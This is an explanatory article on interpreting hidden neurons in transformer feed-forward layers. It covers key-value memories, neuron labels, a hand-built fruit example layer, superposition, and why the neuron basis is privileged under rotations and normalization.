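# Interpreting hidden neurons in transformer feed-forward layers: labels and choice of basis

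## What a feed-forward layer computes and what its neurons are

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current large language models. It reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. It alternates two kinds of layer. Attention layers carry information between token positions. Feed-forward layers, also called multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), process each position separately and hold about two thirds of the parameters of a standard model. For each token, a feed-forward layer computes a long list of numbers, one per *neuron*.

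Researchers in interpretability, which studies how trained networks arrive at their outputs, often give these neurons labels, such as "TV shows" or "ends with a time range". If these labels were right, someone could learn a good deal about a model's computation by looking at which neurons are active. Whether the labels can be right, and what that would mean, depends on some fairly simple arithmetic.

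### The residual stream

At each token position the model keeps a vector x of d numbers, the *residual stream*. The dimension d may be a few hundred in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. The stream starts out as the token's embedding, a vector the model learned for that token during training. Every layer then computes a new vector from the stream and adds it back in. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. It also calls the stream a communication channel, because the stream does no processing of its own and layers affect one another only through it. In the paper's terms, a layer "reads" the stream by multiplying it by a weight matrix and "writes" to it by adding a vector. After the last layer, another matrix, the unembedding, turns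 the stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

A transformer is a stack of blocks, each made up of one attention layer and one feed-forward layer. In Llama and Qwen models, the feed-forward layer reads the stream after attention has added to it. In Pythia and GPT-NeoX models, the two layers run in parallel and read the same vector (Yang 2026, *More Than Memory*). Most models also rescale the stream before each layer reads it, a step called layer normalization. The formulas below leave out this step, as Elhage and colleagues do, because apart from a varying scale factor it can be folded into the neighboring weights.

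### The layer as a sum over neurons

The plain feed-forward layer is

FFN(x) = W_out σ(W_in x + b)

Here W_in is a matrix with m rows and d columns, so W_in x is a vector of m numbers, and m is typically four times d. The vector b adds a fixed offset, or bias, to each of the m numbers. The function σ is nonlinear and acts on each number by itself. W_out has d rows and m columns and brings the result back to d numbers, ready for the stream. (Some models add a second bias at the end. It is the same for every input and belongs to no neuron.)

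*Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the transformer, used d = 512 and m = 2,048. Its σ was the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Many later models use smoother curves of roughly the same shape. Without σ, the two matrices would multiply out to a single d × d matrix, and the wide middle would add nothing. When m = 4d, each matrix has 4d² entries, for a total of 8d². A standard attention layer has 4d², so the feed-forward layer holds two thirds of the entries in the two layers combined.

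A *hidden neuron* is one coordinate of the m-dimensional vector σ(W_in x + b), and its *activation* is the number in that coordinate for a given token. Write kᵢ for row i of W_in and vᵢ for column i of W_out. Then the layer comes apart into one term per neuron:

aᵢ = σ(kᵢ · x + bᵢ)

FFN(x) = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₘvₘ

The vector kᵢ holds the neuron's *input weights*. Its dot product with x is large when the stream points strongly in the direction of kᵢ. The vector vᵢ holds the *output weights*. After training, both vectors stay fixed and only the activation aᵢ changes from token to token, so a neuron can only add more or less of the same vector, vᵢ. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a neuron as the pair of vectors itself, which is much the same thing because each hidden coordinate has exactly one such pair. Many papers, including *Are Arithmetic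 Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026), write x as a row and put the matrices on its right, which swaps the matrices' rows and columns.

Most recent models add a gate, as Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) note in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*. With a gate, each neuron has two vectors of input weights, and its activation is the product of the two values computed with them.

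For example, suppose the stream has two dimensions, the layer has three neurons, σ is ReLU, and the input is x = (2, 1).

| Neuron | Input weights | Bias | Activation | Output weights | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0 | 2 | (0, 1) | (0, 2) |
| 2 | (1, 1) | −2 | 1 | (1, −2) | (1, −2) |
| 3 | (−1, 1) | 0 | 0 | (3, 0) | (0, 0) |

For neuron 2 the sum is 1·2 + 1·1 − 2 = 1, which ReLU leaves unchanged. For neuron 3 it is −2 + 1 = −1, which ReLU turns into zero. The three contributions add up to (1, 0), which changes the stream from (2, 1) to (3, 1). Two neurons wrote 2 and −2 to the second coordinate, but these cancelled, so neither contribution is visible in the layer's output.

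If the input is instead (1, 2), all three activations are 1, the output is (0, 1) + (1, −2) + (3, 0) = (4, −1), and the stream ends at (5, 1). Neuron 2 has the same activation as before because its input weights make it depend only on the sum of the two coordinates, so nobody could tell the two inputs apart from that activation alone.

### Keys and values

The sum over neurons resembles a dictionary lookup with fuzzy matching. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) developed this interpretation in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, where they call a neuron's input weights its *key* and its output weights its *value*. The layer compares x with every key and returns the sum of the values, each weighted by how well its key matches.

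They took the comparison from an older design, the neural memory, whose output is also a weighted sum of values:

MN(x) = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₘvₘ, with pᵢ proportional to exp(kᵢ · x)

Apart from biases, a feed-forward layer and a neural memory differ in their coefficients. In a neural memory, a softmax makes the coefficients probabilities that sum to one, so a good match for one key takes weight away from the others. A feed-forward layer has no such constraint, and hundreds of neurons can be strongly active together. *Augmenting Self-attention with Persistent Memory* (2019) replaced the feed-forward layer's ReLU with a softmax and dropped the biases, which produced an attention layer whose keys and values are fixed weights.

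This algebra doesn't guarantee that a key matches a pattern a person would recognize. To test whether keys do, Geva and colleagues took a 16-layer language model with 4,096 neurons per layer, 65,536 in all, and ran its training text through it. They collected the passages that most strongly activated each of 160 randomly sampled neurons, and human annotators found at least one recurring pattern for every neuron. One neuron in layer 6, for example, was most active on military passages ending in "base" or "bases". To illustrate how a key and its value work together, they describe a key that responds to text that mentions a period of time and ends with the word "a", paired with a value that favors "while" as the next word. Keys and values matched in this way mainly in the upper layers.

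The word "memory" can still be misleading because a layer combines many values, whereas a dictionary lookup returns one entry. In this model, a typical token activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons, so the layer summed about 400 to 2,000 values. In at least 68% of the examples, the token ranked highest by the layer's whole output was not the top-ranked token for any single neuron in the layer. Even with a correct label for every active neuron, someone would still have to work out the neurons' combined effect.

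*MemoryLLM* (2026) points out that by the middle of a model, the stream has taken in so much from earlier layers that a key no longer maps back to input tokens in any straightforward way. The key is a direction in the stream at its own layer. Geva and colleagues got their patterns by running text through the whole model up to that layer, so the patterns describe the neuron together with everything below it.

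A stored value is also not always useful when the model retrieves it. Yang multiplied the output of one feed-forward layer at a time by a factor between 0 and 2, in four models, while the models answered questions about long texts. In seven of eight combinations of model and test set, removing the last feed-forward layer's output widened the gap between the score of the right answer and that of the best wrong one, and doubling it narrowed the gap. If the layers stored only helpful information, turning one down should mostly do harm. Across the models, 60% of layers changed roles between questions that shared vocabulary with the relevant passage and questions that did not. These results are about whole layers, so they don't show which neurons were responsible. They do suggest using "value" to mean only a vector that the layer adds, which may help or hurt.

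### Features, labels and some other terms

A *feature* is a property of the text, or of the model's own computation, that the model represents, often as a direction in a vector space. One example might be "this noun is plural." Nobody has a fully satisfactory definition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered counting any function of the input as a feature, but this seemed too broad because it would include mixtures like "cat plus car." Counting only properties that people understand seemed too narrow, since a protein-folding model may represent chemical structure that no chemist has described yet. They tentatively defined features as properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, and conceded that this is slightly circular. The circularity matters especially when asking whether neurons deserve names, because the definition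 assumes that they do in some large enough network.

A *label* is a word or short description meant to say what a neuron or a direction stands for. An input-side label describes what makes a neuron activate ("TV shows"). An output-side label describes how the neuron affects the model's later computation or its output ("makes 'while' more likely"). Both kinds of label are researchers' hypotheses, since the weights themselves contain only numbers.

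A *basis* of a space is a set of vectors such that every vector in the space can be written as a weighted sum of them in exactly one way. The *neuron basis* has one axis per neuron, and σ acts on the coordinates in this basis. In a rotated basis, the same hidden vector has different coordinates.

A *polysemantic* neuron responds to several seemingly unrelated things, so no single short label covers it. One proposed explanation is *superposition*, in which a model represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap slightly. High-dimensional spaces have room for this because the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions n, whereas only n directions can be exactly perpendicular. Elhage, Hume and their coauthors found that one of their toy models arranged five features as a pentagon in two dimensions, provided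 that each feature was rarely active. If there are more features than neurons, some neurons must be polysemantic. Even when there are few features, a neuron can be polysemantic because the feature directions lie at an angle to the neuron axes.

*Ablation* means setting a component's activation to zero, or to some other fixed value, and measuring what changes. Yang's factor of 0 ablates a whole layer. Ablating a single neuron removes one term from the sum. Without neuron 2, the hand-worked layer would output (0, 2) instead of (1, 0) for the input (2, 1).

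### The problem of naming a hidden coordinate

The input x and the output FFN(x) must belong to the same space because the model adds them together. Later layers receive only the total, with no record of which layer supplied which part. So if a direction in the stream stands for "plural" and a feed-forward layer adds more of that direction, it is reasonable to say that the layer has added "plural". The same names for directions in the stream can therefore describe both the layer's input and its output.

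The hidden vector is in a different space from the stream. W_in maps the stream into that space and W_out maps back, and nothing in the formula ties the seventh hidden coordinate to the seventh stream coordinate. When m is four times d, three quarters of the hidden coordinates have no matching stream coordinate whose name they could take. *Hard-Coding Neural Computation*, a forum post, sets network weights by hand and uses the same names for the stream and the hidden layer. A commenter asked what justified reusing the names.

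Naming a hidden neuron is awkward even in the three-neuron layer. Neuron 1 reads only the first coordinate and writes only to the second, so its input weights suggest one name and its output weights another. Neuron 2 reads both coordinates and writes to both. In a trained model, each neuron's input and output weight vectors have hundreds or thousands of entries, and the directions of the residual stream don't come with names either, so it is unclear what would justify naming a hidden neuron.

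## Can the name of an input feature be given to a hidden neuron?

The commenter on *Hard-Coding Neural Computation*, a LessWrong post by MadHatter, was asking about a layer small enough to check by hand. MadHatter chose every weight in the layer, so its purpose is known. It should turn apple OR banana into "yum", and cherry AND durian into "yuck".

### The fruit layer

MadHatter gives each axis of a vector space a word and writes matrices in those words. For example, apple>yum is a weight of 1 from the coordinate "apple" to the coordinate "yum". The layer has six words (apple, banana, cherry, durian, yum and yuck), and the same six name the coordinates of the input, the hidden layer and the output. The weights are:

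- into the hidden layer: apple>apple, apple>yum, banana>banana, banana>yum, cherry>yuck, durian>yuck
- hidden biases: −1 on yum and −1 on yuck
- out of the hidden layer: apple>yum, banana>yum, −yum>yum, yuck>yuck

The minus sign in −yum>yum means a weight of −1. The output has no bias, and the nonlinear function is ReLU.

To find what a hidden coordinate computes, add up whatever arrives at it. Only the input apple arrives at hidden "apple". Both apple and banana arrive at hidden "yum", and the bias takes off 1. The coordinates that do anything are

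h_apple = ReLU(apple)

h_banana = ReLU(banana)

h_yum = ReLU(apple + banana − 1)

h_yuck = ReLU(cherry + durian − 1)

and the outputs are

yum = h_apple + h_banana − h_yum

yuck = h_yuck

With an apple and no banana, the output yum is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. With both, it is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, where the subtraction stops the two fruits from counting double.

| Borrowed name | What it reads | Activation | What it writes, per unit of activation |
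|---|---|---|---|
| apple | apple | ReLU(apple) | +1 to yum |
| banana | banana | ReLU(banana) | +1 to yum |
| cherry | nothing | always 0 | nothing |
| durian | nothing | always 0 | nothing |
| yum | apple and banana | ReLU(apple + banana − 1) | −1 to yum |
| yuck | cherry and durian | ReLU(cherry + durian − 1) | +1 to yuck |

The names "apple" and "banana" describe only what their coordinates read, and "yuck" describes only what its coordinate writes. The hidden coordinates named "cherry" and "durian" are unrelated to cherries, durians, or anything else.

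The most misleading name is "yum", because hidden "yum" detects apple AND banana and lowers the output yum. For no fruit, an apple, a banana and both, the output yum is 0, 1, 1 and 1, while hidden "yum" is 0, 0, 0 and 1. Anyone using hidden "yum" to predict the output yum would miss two of the three inputs that produce it. Ablating the hidden neuron would raise the output for apple and banana together from 1 to 2.

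### The commenter's objection

The commenter points out that the layer has two sets of coordinates, those of x and those in which the nonlinear function operates. The words belong to the coordinates of x. According to the commenter, they can describe a hidden coordinate in two ways: by the input directions that W_in maps to it, or by the output directions that W_out maps it to. MadHatter instead seems to name coordinates by their position in a list, so whatever coordinate is in yum's place is called "yum" in every space. Neither way gives MadHatter's names, the commenter says, because W_in doesn't map yum to hidden "yum" and W_out doesn't map hidden "yum" to yum.

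Most of this is right, but the last part doesn't match the current matrices. The weights out of the hidden layer include −yum>yum, so hidden "yum" does write to output yum, but with a minus sign, which hardly justifies the name.

The second mismatch is in the sign of yuck. The commenter rewrote the layer with fewer neurons and gave yuck as −1 times ReLU(cherry + durian − 1), but the post has a weight of +1. The commenter said that where to put constants was partly arbitrary. This is true for positive constants, since ReLU(3z) = 3 ReLU(z), but a minus sign can't move through a ReLU in the same way. With a weight of −1, the layer would output −1 yuck for cherry and durian.

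The weights may have been different when the commenter read them. MadHatter called the post a work in progress and planned to correct errors in it, and the comment calls "yum" the fourth component, although it is now the fifth. The argument holds either way, because no version of the layer that computes this OR needs a hidden coordinate that reads "yum".

Describing a hidden coordinate by its input weights or by its output weights is older than transformers. *Image denoising with multi-layer perceptrons, part 2* (2012) called the weights from the input to units in the first hidden layer "feature detectors", and the weights from units in the last hidden layer to the output "feature generators". In a network with several hidden layers, these belong to different units. A transformer's feed-forward layer has only one hidden layer, so every neuron has both a detector and a generator, and the two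 need not match. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026), which is about erasing knowledge from language models, uses both descriptions for small groups of neurons. It multiplies a direction in the hidden space by the input weights to find what the layer reads for that direction, and by the output weights to find what the layer writes. For hidden "yum" alone, the input weights give apple + banana and the output weights give −yum.

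### MadHatter's reply and the argument from width

MadHatter more or less conceded the point, replying that a transformer has as many encoding spaces as computational nodes and that there is little reason for any two of them to use the same meanings, though the residual connections may make the stream-sized spaces more alike. MadHatter added that the hidden layer is usually four times as wide as the stream, so it is "not even theoretically possible" to represent the hidden layer in the stream's basis. For this reason, MadHatter sometimes uses anonymous names such as x1, x2 and x3 in feed-forward layers.

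The post already uses names like this in another network, a small recurrent one that classifies sentences as positive or negative. Alongside labels such as "positive" and "negation", it has ten placeholders, xa to xe and ya to ye, for intermediate results. These anonymous names can't mislead, but they omit information that the weights reveal. The coordinate xa takes "positive" from the current word and "intensifier" from the previous one, with a bias of −1, so it is high when a positive word follows an intensifier, as in "very smart". "Intensified positive" would be a good input-side label for it.

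The argument from width correctly rules out borrowing names by position, but it doesn't rule out every borrowed name, since a neuron in a very wide layer can still read only the apple feature. Equal widths don't make borrowed names correct either. Most of them are wrong in the fruit layer, which has six input coordinates and six hidden ones.

Before the nonlinear function acts, the hidden vector is W_in x + b, which can vary in at most d independent directions, however many coordinates it has. So d names would be enough to describe everything that changes in it. ReLU removes this limit. Suppose the stream has just one coordinate, x, and the layer has two neurons, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). The hidden vector is (1, 0) when x = 1 and (0, 1) when x = −1. These vectors point in two independent directions, but the input has only one coordinate and so provides only one name.

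### Different hidden layers with the same answers

One might hope that the job a layer does would determine what its hidden neurons stand for. The fruit layer is a counterexample. The commenter's version of yum needs only two neurons:

yum = ReLU(apple + banana) − ReLU(apple + banana − 1)

This gives the right answer for all four combinations of apple and banana, but it has no neuron for apple or for banana. It has one neuron that is active when either fruit is present, and another that is active only when both are.

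Yang, Watson and colleagues (2025), in *The Transformer Cookbook*, a collection of recipes for setting a transformer's weights by hand, give a general method that leads to a third version. For any true-or-false function of m inputs, they use 2^m hidden neurons, each of which tests for one combination of true and false inputs. The output then adds up the neurons for which the answer should be "true". For apple OR banana, that comes to

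yum = ReLU(apple − banana) + ReLU(banana − apple) + ReLU(apple + banana − 1)

where the terms stand for apple alone, banana alone and both. (The neuron for "no fruit" has an output weight of zero.)

| Version | Neurons that contribute to yum | Yum at (1, 1) | Yum at (1, −1) | Yum at (½, ½) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MadHatter's | apple; banana; both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The commenter's | either; both | 1 | 0 | 1 |
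| One neuron per combination | apple alone; banana alone; both | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The pairs in the table are the strengths of apple and banana. The three layers give identical outputs when every strength is 0 or 1, but their outputs differ at apple = 1 and banana = −1. This input is valid because MadHatter's notation allows vectors with negative entries. In a trained model, the stream holds arbitrary real numbers, so there are many such inputs.

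All three versions contain the same neuron, ReLU(apple + banana − 1). In MadHatter's and the commenter's layers it lowers yum by 1, and in the layer with one neuron per combination it raises yum by 1. So knowing exactly what this neuron reads and what the layer does on the intended inputs isn't enough to tell whether the neuron raises or lowers yum.

MadHatter also wondered whether yuck should displace yum when both apply, and guessed that this might take another layer. With the recipe from Yang and colleagues, one hidden layer is enough. Four fruits have 16 combinations, so the layer needs at most 16 hidden neurons. Nine of these neurons would write yum, four would write yuck, and three would write nothing. A typical input-side label would be "apple and cherry, but no banana or durian", which is not the name of anything in the input.

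### A condition for carrying a label over

The fruit examples suggest a general rule. Suppose the stream is a sum of features, each with a strength fᵢ and a direction dᵢ (a vector, unlike the plain d that stands for the stream's dimension):

x = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

The number that neuron j passes to the nonlinear function is then

kⱼ · x + bⱼ = Mⱼ₁f₁ + Mⱼ₂f₂ + … + Mⱼₙfₙ + bⱼ, with Mⱼᵢ = kⱼ · dᵢ

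The matrix M has one row for each hidden neuron and one column for each feature. The entry Mⱼᵢ is how much one unit of feature i raises the number that goes into neuron j. In the fruit layer the features are the coordinate axes, so M equals W_in.

The name of feature i is an exact label for neuron j when the only nonzero entry in row j of M is in column i. The neuron's activation is then σ(Mⱼᵢfᵢ + bⱼ), which depends only on feature i.

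The bias sets the threshold. With ReLU and a positive entry, the neuron is active when fᵢ is greater than −bⱼ/Mⱼᵢ. If the bias is −1, an entry of 2 puts the threshold at ½, which is sensible for an apple detector. An entry of 1 puts it at 1, so if apple is always 0 or 1, the neuron is never active, even though apple is its only input. A negative entry reverses the label. With an entry of −1 and a bias of 1, the neuron is active when apple is less than 1, so "no apple" would be a better name.

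The condition assumes that the directions already have justified names. Without that assumption, it is too easy to meet. For any d neurons whose input weights are linearly independent, there is a set of d directions for which each neuron has exactly one nonzero entry in its row of M. Someone could name each direction after the neuron that reads it, and each neuron after its direction, without learning anything. The names in the fruit layer come from the author's design, but in a trained model somebody has to find evidence that the model uses a direction for the property it is named after.

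Superposition causes a different problem. If a model represents more features than the stream has dimensions, the directions other than dᵢ will usually span the whole stream. An input vector kⱼ with zero entries for all of them would be perpendicular to every vector in the stream, so it would have to be zero. No neuron can then respond to exactly one feature. *Unifying and Beyond the Theory of Pervasive Capability Degradation in LLM Post-training* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about what it calls virtual channels, which are rows of a hypothetical sparse version of a layer, one for each feature. Its definition of a channel "dedicated" to a feature doesn't require the channel to respond to that feature alone, and one of the two requirements is just that it respond positively to that feature.

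That leaves an approximate version of the condition: a label carries over if the other terms in the row stay small enough, on inputs that actually occur, not to push the neuron across its threshold. The pentagon arrangement of five features in two dimensions makes a good test. If a neuron's input weights point along the direction of feature 1, its row of M is about

(1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31)

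With a bias of −0.4, the neuron has an activation of 0.6 when feature 1 occurs alone, and no other feature can activate it alone. The label "feature 1" is therefore accurate when features occur one at a time, but it can fail when they occur together. Features 2 and 5 together give 0.62 − 0.4 = 0.22, so the neuron is active without feature 1. Features 1 and 3 together give 0.19 − 0.4 = −0.21, so the neuron is inactive even though feature 1 is present. The label works as long as the features rarely occur together. Its accuracy therefore depends on the text as much as on the weights, and it can hold for news articles but fail for computer code.

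### Copying, combining and adding up small weights

*A copying neuron.* Hidden "apple" has the row (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) and no bias, so it meets the condition exactly. But ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so the neuron can't copy an apple value of −3. Yang and colleagues handle this with two neurons:

x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

For x = −3, the terms are 0 and 3, and the result is 0 − 3 = −3. Both neurons take only apple as input, but each represents only half of apple's range. Copying a whole d-dimensional vector this way takes 2d neurons, so a hidden layer no wider than the stream is too narrow for this method.

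The hidden AND neuron "yum" has two nonzero entries in its row, so neither "apple" nor "banana" carries over as its label. "Apple and banana" is a good label, but it is a new one that describes a combination. The "and" depends on the bias as well as the row. In the commenter's version of yum, two neurons have the same row, and only their biases make one active for either fruit and the other only for both. The label also assumes that strengths never exceed 1, since an apple of strength 2 would activate the AND neuron without any banana.

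MadHatter found feed-forward layers most useful for ANDs and ORs, but warned that training may find uses for them that no person would think of. MadHatter also suggested that computing ANDs and ORs may hint at why these layers have to be so wide, because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of features. For 512 features there are 130,816 pairs, far more than 2,048 neurons could cover one by one. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) propose in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* that networks compute such expressions with codes spread over several neurons, in which case no single row of M would contain a whole AND.

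Suppose a neuron has a weight of 1 on apple, 0.2 on each of five other features, and a bias of −0.5. An apple alone gives an activation of 0.5. One or two of the other features give 0, three give 0.1, and all five give 0.5, the same as an apple. If the five hardly ever occur together, "apple" is a fair label. If all five are common in recipes, the neuron will also be active on recipes that contain no apples. Without the apple weight, the neuron detects "at least three of these five", and none of the five names fits.

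Real streams have many more features, and small entries add up. Suppose a neuron has an entry of 0.1 for each of 1,000 other features, and each feature is present 1% of the time at strength 1. About ten are present at any moment, and together they contribute about 1, as much as the feature in the neuron's label. If the entries instead have random signs, most of this cancels and the typical contribution is about 0.3 in either direction. A contribution of that size might be harmless, depending on the threshold. *Compressed Computation* (2025) trained narrow layers in which each neuron served many ANDs, and these layers relied on sparse inputs to limit this interference.

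Looking for the largest entry in a row is a reasonable way to guess a label, but it can't confirm one. Whether the label is right also depends on the sum of the other entries and how often their features occur together.

### What the residual connection ties together

MadHatter's reply mentioned that residual connections may tie the meanings of some spaces together. These connections do so for the layer's input and output, which the model adds together. If the fruit layer put its yum output on the cherry axis, a later layer that detects cherries would also respond to apples.

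The model never adds the hidden vector to the stream. In the fruit layer, hidden "apple" and hidden "yum" could swap positions, along with their weights and biases, without changing any output. Names assigned by position would then be on the wrong neurons.

Even between input and output, the tie is looser than it looks. Yang and colleagues show that a feed-forward layer can cancel the residual connection. For each stream coordinate, they add two neurons that together write the negative of whatever is there:

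x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) = 0

A layer could use the two erasing neurons to remove apple and write something unrelated to the same axis, which would make "apple" the wrong name for that axis in every later layer. These neurons also show that a correct input-side label can say little about what a neuron does, since both remove apple even though they meet the condition for the name "apple" exactly, except for the sign in one of them.

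*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that avoids this reuse when it turns short, readable programs into transformer weights. The compiler reserves a separate part of the stream for each variable in the program, perpendicular to all the others, through the whole network. One example program computes the fraction of tokens so far that are an "x". Its compiled model has a 14-dimensional stream, with 12 dimensions for the input embeddings and one each for the variables "is_x" and "frac_prevs". Every dimension's label is correct because the compiler assigned it.

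Even in Tracr models, where borrowed names might seem most likely to work, hidden neurons need new names. When a Tracr layer computes a function of two variables that each take a fixed set of values, its hidden layer encodes all pairs of values, and the output weights map each pair to its answer. If one variable has five possible values and the other has four, there are 20 pairs, and the natural names for the hidden neurons are the names of the pairs. For numerical variables, the hidden layer divides the range into buckets, so a neuron's name would have to include a cutoff as well as the variable. The labels on the stream make these new descriptions easy to write. Lindner and colleagues also call Tracr's alignment of features with axes unrealistic, and expect trained models to reuse dimensions for several features.

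### Trained networks that come closer to the condition

Training can push a model towards rows with few nonzero entries. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) trained transformers in which the vast majority of weights are zero, so each neuron can read from or write to only a few stream coordinates. This also makes the model less likely to spread one concept over several coordinates. That matters because a sparse row of W_in gives a sparse row of M only if features line up with the coordinates. At the same level of performance, the circuits for particular tasks were about 16 times smaller than in dense models. Neurons in these circuits often matched simple descriptions such as "tokens following a single quote" or "depth of list nesting".

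These labels apply to selected neurons in selected tasks, and a neuron that looks simple in one task may do other things elsewhere. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examined more broadly how many nonzero weights in the same kind of model have a describable role. An automated pipeline proposed descriptions and then checked them on text it had not used before. Among nonzero weights with a large effect on the model's prediction loss, up to 20–30% had a description that passed this check. In dense models, the figure was between 0% and 3%.

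The comparison fits the arithmetic above, since a dense neuron adds up hundreds or thousands of terms and no single term has to mean much. It suggests that very few neurons in an ordinary language model could take their names from one input coordinate. It doesn't show that 97% of dense neurons have no label, because a sum can have a simple description even when its terms don't.

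## Why the neuron basis differs from other bases

The hidden space has m dimensions, and someone could just as well look for a description of the sum of neurons 1 and 2, or any other linear combination, as of a single neuron. The usual argument for starting with neurons is that they form a *privileged basis*.

A privileged basis can be defined by which changes to the activations the weights can undo. Suppose we multiply the vector of activations at some point in a model by an invertible matrix. For some matrices, adjusting the neighboring weights can undo the change, so that the whole model still computes the same function. If this works for every rotation, the architecture privileges no basis, because the model could compute the same function in any rotated basis. If it works only for matrices that map each coordinate axis to a coordinate axis, those axes form a privileged basis. Training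 can also single out axes that the architecture does not.

### Rotating the residual stream

Let R be a rotation matrix and Rᵀ its transpose, so that RᵀR is the identity. (Reflections count as rotations here.) To rotate the stream, multiply every token embedding and every matrix that writes to the stream by R on the left, and every matrix that reads from the stream by Rᵀ on the right. With h for the hidden vector, this gives

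(W_in Rᵀ)(Rx) = W_in x

Rx + (R W_out)h = R(x + W_out h)

The neurons get the same inputs as before, and the new stream is always the old one rotated. The unembedding also applies Rᵀ to the stream first, so the scores for the next token stay the same. In the three-neuron layer, a 45-degree rotation turns x = (2, 1) into (0.71, 2.12) and the input weights of neuron 1 from (1, 0) into (0.71, 0.71). Their dot product is still 0.5 + 1.5 = 2. *ARO* (2026), a paper on training methods, points out that the embeddings, all the layers and the output matrix must use the same R.

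Without normalization, we could multiply the vector x by any invertible matrix and fold the inverse into the next weight matrix without changing the model's output. RMSNorm, which Llama 2 and Qwen2.5 use, restricts this choice. It first divides x by its root mean square, which depends only on the length of x. Rotations preserve length, but most other invertible matrices don't. RMSNorm then multiplies each coordinate by its own learned gain, and this step depends on the axes. For example, a 45-degree rotation turns gains of 1 and 2 into a matrix with −0.5 off the diagonal, which RMSNorm can't represent because it has only one gain per coordinate. If the gains are first multiplied into the next weight matrix, any rotation leaves the output unchanged.

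*Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (Sweeney, 2026) works out which changes of basis remain possible when the gains stay in place. If no two coordinates have the same gains in every layer, which was true of the five public models Sweeney checked, one can only reorder the coordinates and flip the signs of any of them. Coordinate 17 in one model can therefore be minus coordinate 203 in another that computes the same function. LayerNorm, an older method, also subtracts the mean of the coordinates. Flipping only some signs would change the mean, so with LayerNorm one can only flip all the signs together. But subtracting the mean is a linear step that the matrices writing to the stream can absorb. The restrictions therefore come from how the weights are stored and don't limit what the model can compute.

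### Rotating the hidden layer

In the hidden layer, the nonlinear function comes between the two weight matrices. Suppose there are two neurons, and the numbers going into ReLU are (1, −1). With a 45-degree rotation, the order of the two steps matters:

- ReLU, then rotate: (1, −1) → (1, 0) → (0.71, 0.71)
- rotate, then ReLU: (1, −1) → (1.41, 0) → (1.41, 0)

Rotating the input before ReLU can change the output in a way that no matrix applied afterward can undo. For example, ReLU maps (−1, 1) to (0, 1). Rotating (−1, 1) by 45° counterclockwise first gives (−1.41, 0), which ReLU maps to (0, 0), and no matrix can map (0, 0) to (0, 1).

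Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, asked which invertible matrices A have a partner B such that σ(Az) = Bσ(z) for every z. For ReLU, A can only reorder the neurons and multiply each by a positive number. A weighted sum of ReLU(z₁) and ReLU(z₂) can bend only where z₁ or z₂ is zero, but ReLU(z₁ + z₂) bends along the line z₁ + z₂ = 0, so it can't equal any such sum. Each row of A must therefore have just one nonzero entry. That entry must be positive, because ReLU(−z₁) is positive only where ReLU(z₁) is zero.

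| Space | Changes that the neighboring weights can undo |
|---|---|
| Stream, no normalization | any invertible matrix |
| Stream, RMSNorm with gains moved into the weights | any rotation |
| Stream, RMSNorm with distinct gains left in place | reordering, and flipping any signs |
| Stream, LayerNorm with distinct gains left in place | reordering, and flipping all signs together |
| Hidden layer, ReLU | reordering, and positive rescaling |
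| Hidden layer, GELU or SiLU | reordering |

### What an index and an activation tell us

The neurons in a feed-forward layer can be reordered, along with their weights and biases, without changing the layer's output. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) gives the general equations for this reordering. A layer with 2,048 neurons has 2,048! equivalent orders, so "neuron 1,512" identifies a neuron only within one particular set of weights. There is no reason to expect a similar neuron at the same position in a separately trained model.

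With ReLU, the size of an activation is also partly arbitrary. Neuron 2 in the three-neuron layer has input weights (1, 1), bias −2 and output weights (1, −2). If we multiply its input weights and bias by 10 and divide its output weights by 10, its activation for x = (2, 1) rises from 1 to 10, but it still contributes (1, −2) to the layer's output. So it makes little sense to compare the activations of different ReLU neurons without also accounting for the lengths of their output weight vectors.

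GELU and SiLU, the smoother curves in many later models, don't allow this rescaling. SiLU(z) is z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), so SiLU(1) is 0.73 and SiLU(2) is 1.76, more than twice as much. *Scale Equivariant Graph Metanetworks* (2024) gives the general condition for rescaling as σ(az) = bσ(z) for every z. For large positive z, SiLU(z) is close to z, so b would have to equal a, and the condition then holds only for a = 1. The same reasoning applies to GELU. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) also finds that a GELU layer permits only reordering. Gated layers are a partial exception, since one of a neuron's two input vectors can be multiplied by any nonzero factor, even a negative one.

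### Privileged, aligned, and one meaning each

The ReLU example proves that the neuron basis is privileged, meaning that the architecture singles out the neuron axes. People often infer from this that neurons have meanings, but that inference also assumes that features tend to lie along those axes and that each axis represents only one feature.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues argue that the neuron basis is privileged, but that this doesn't guarantee that features align with neurons or that neurons are interpretable. They regard a privileged basis as a minimal condition for asking whether a neuron is interpretable. Such a basis encourages features to align with neurons, partly because the nonlinear function can then filter out weak interference for each feature separately, but superposition pushes features away from the neuron axes.

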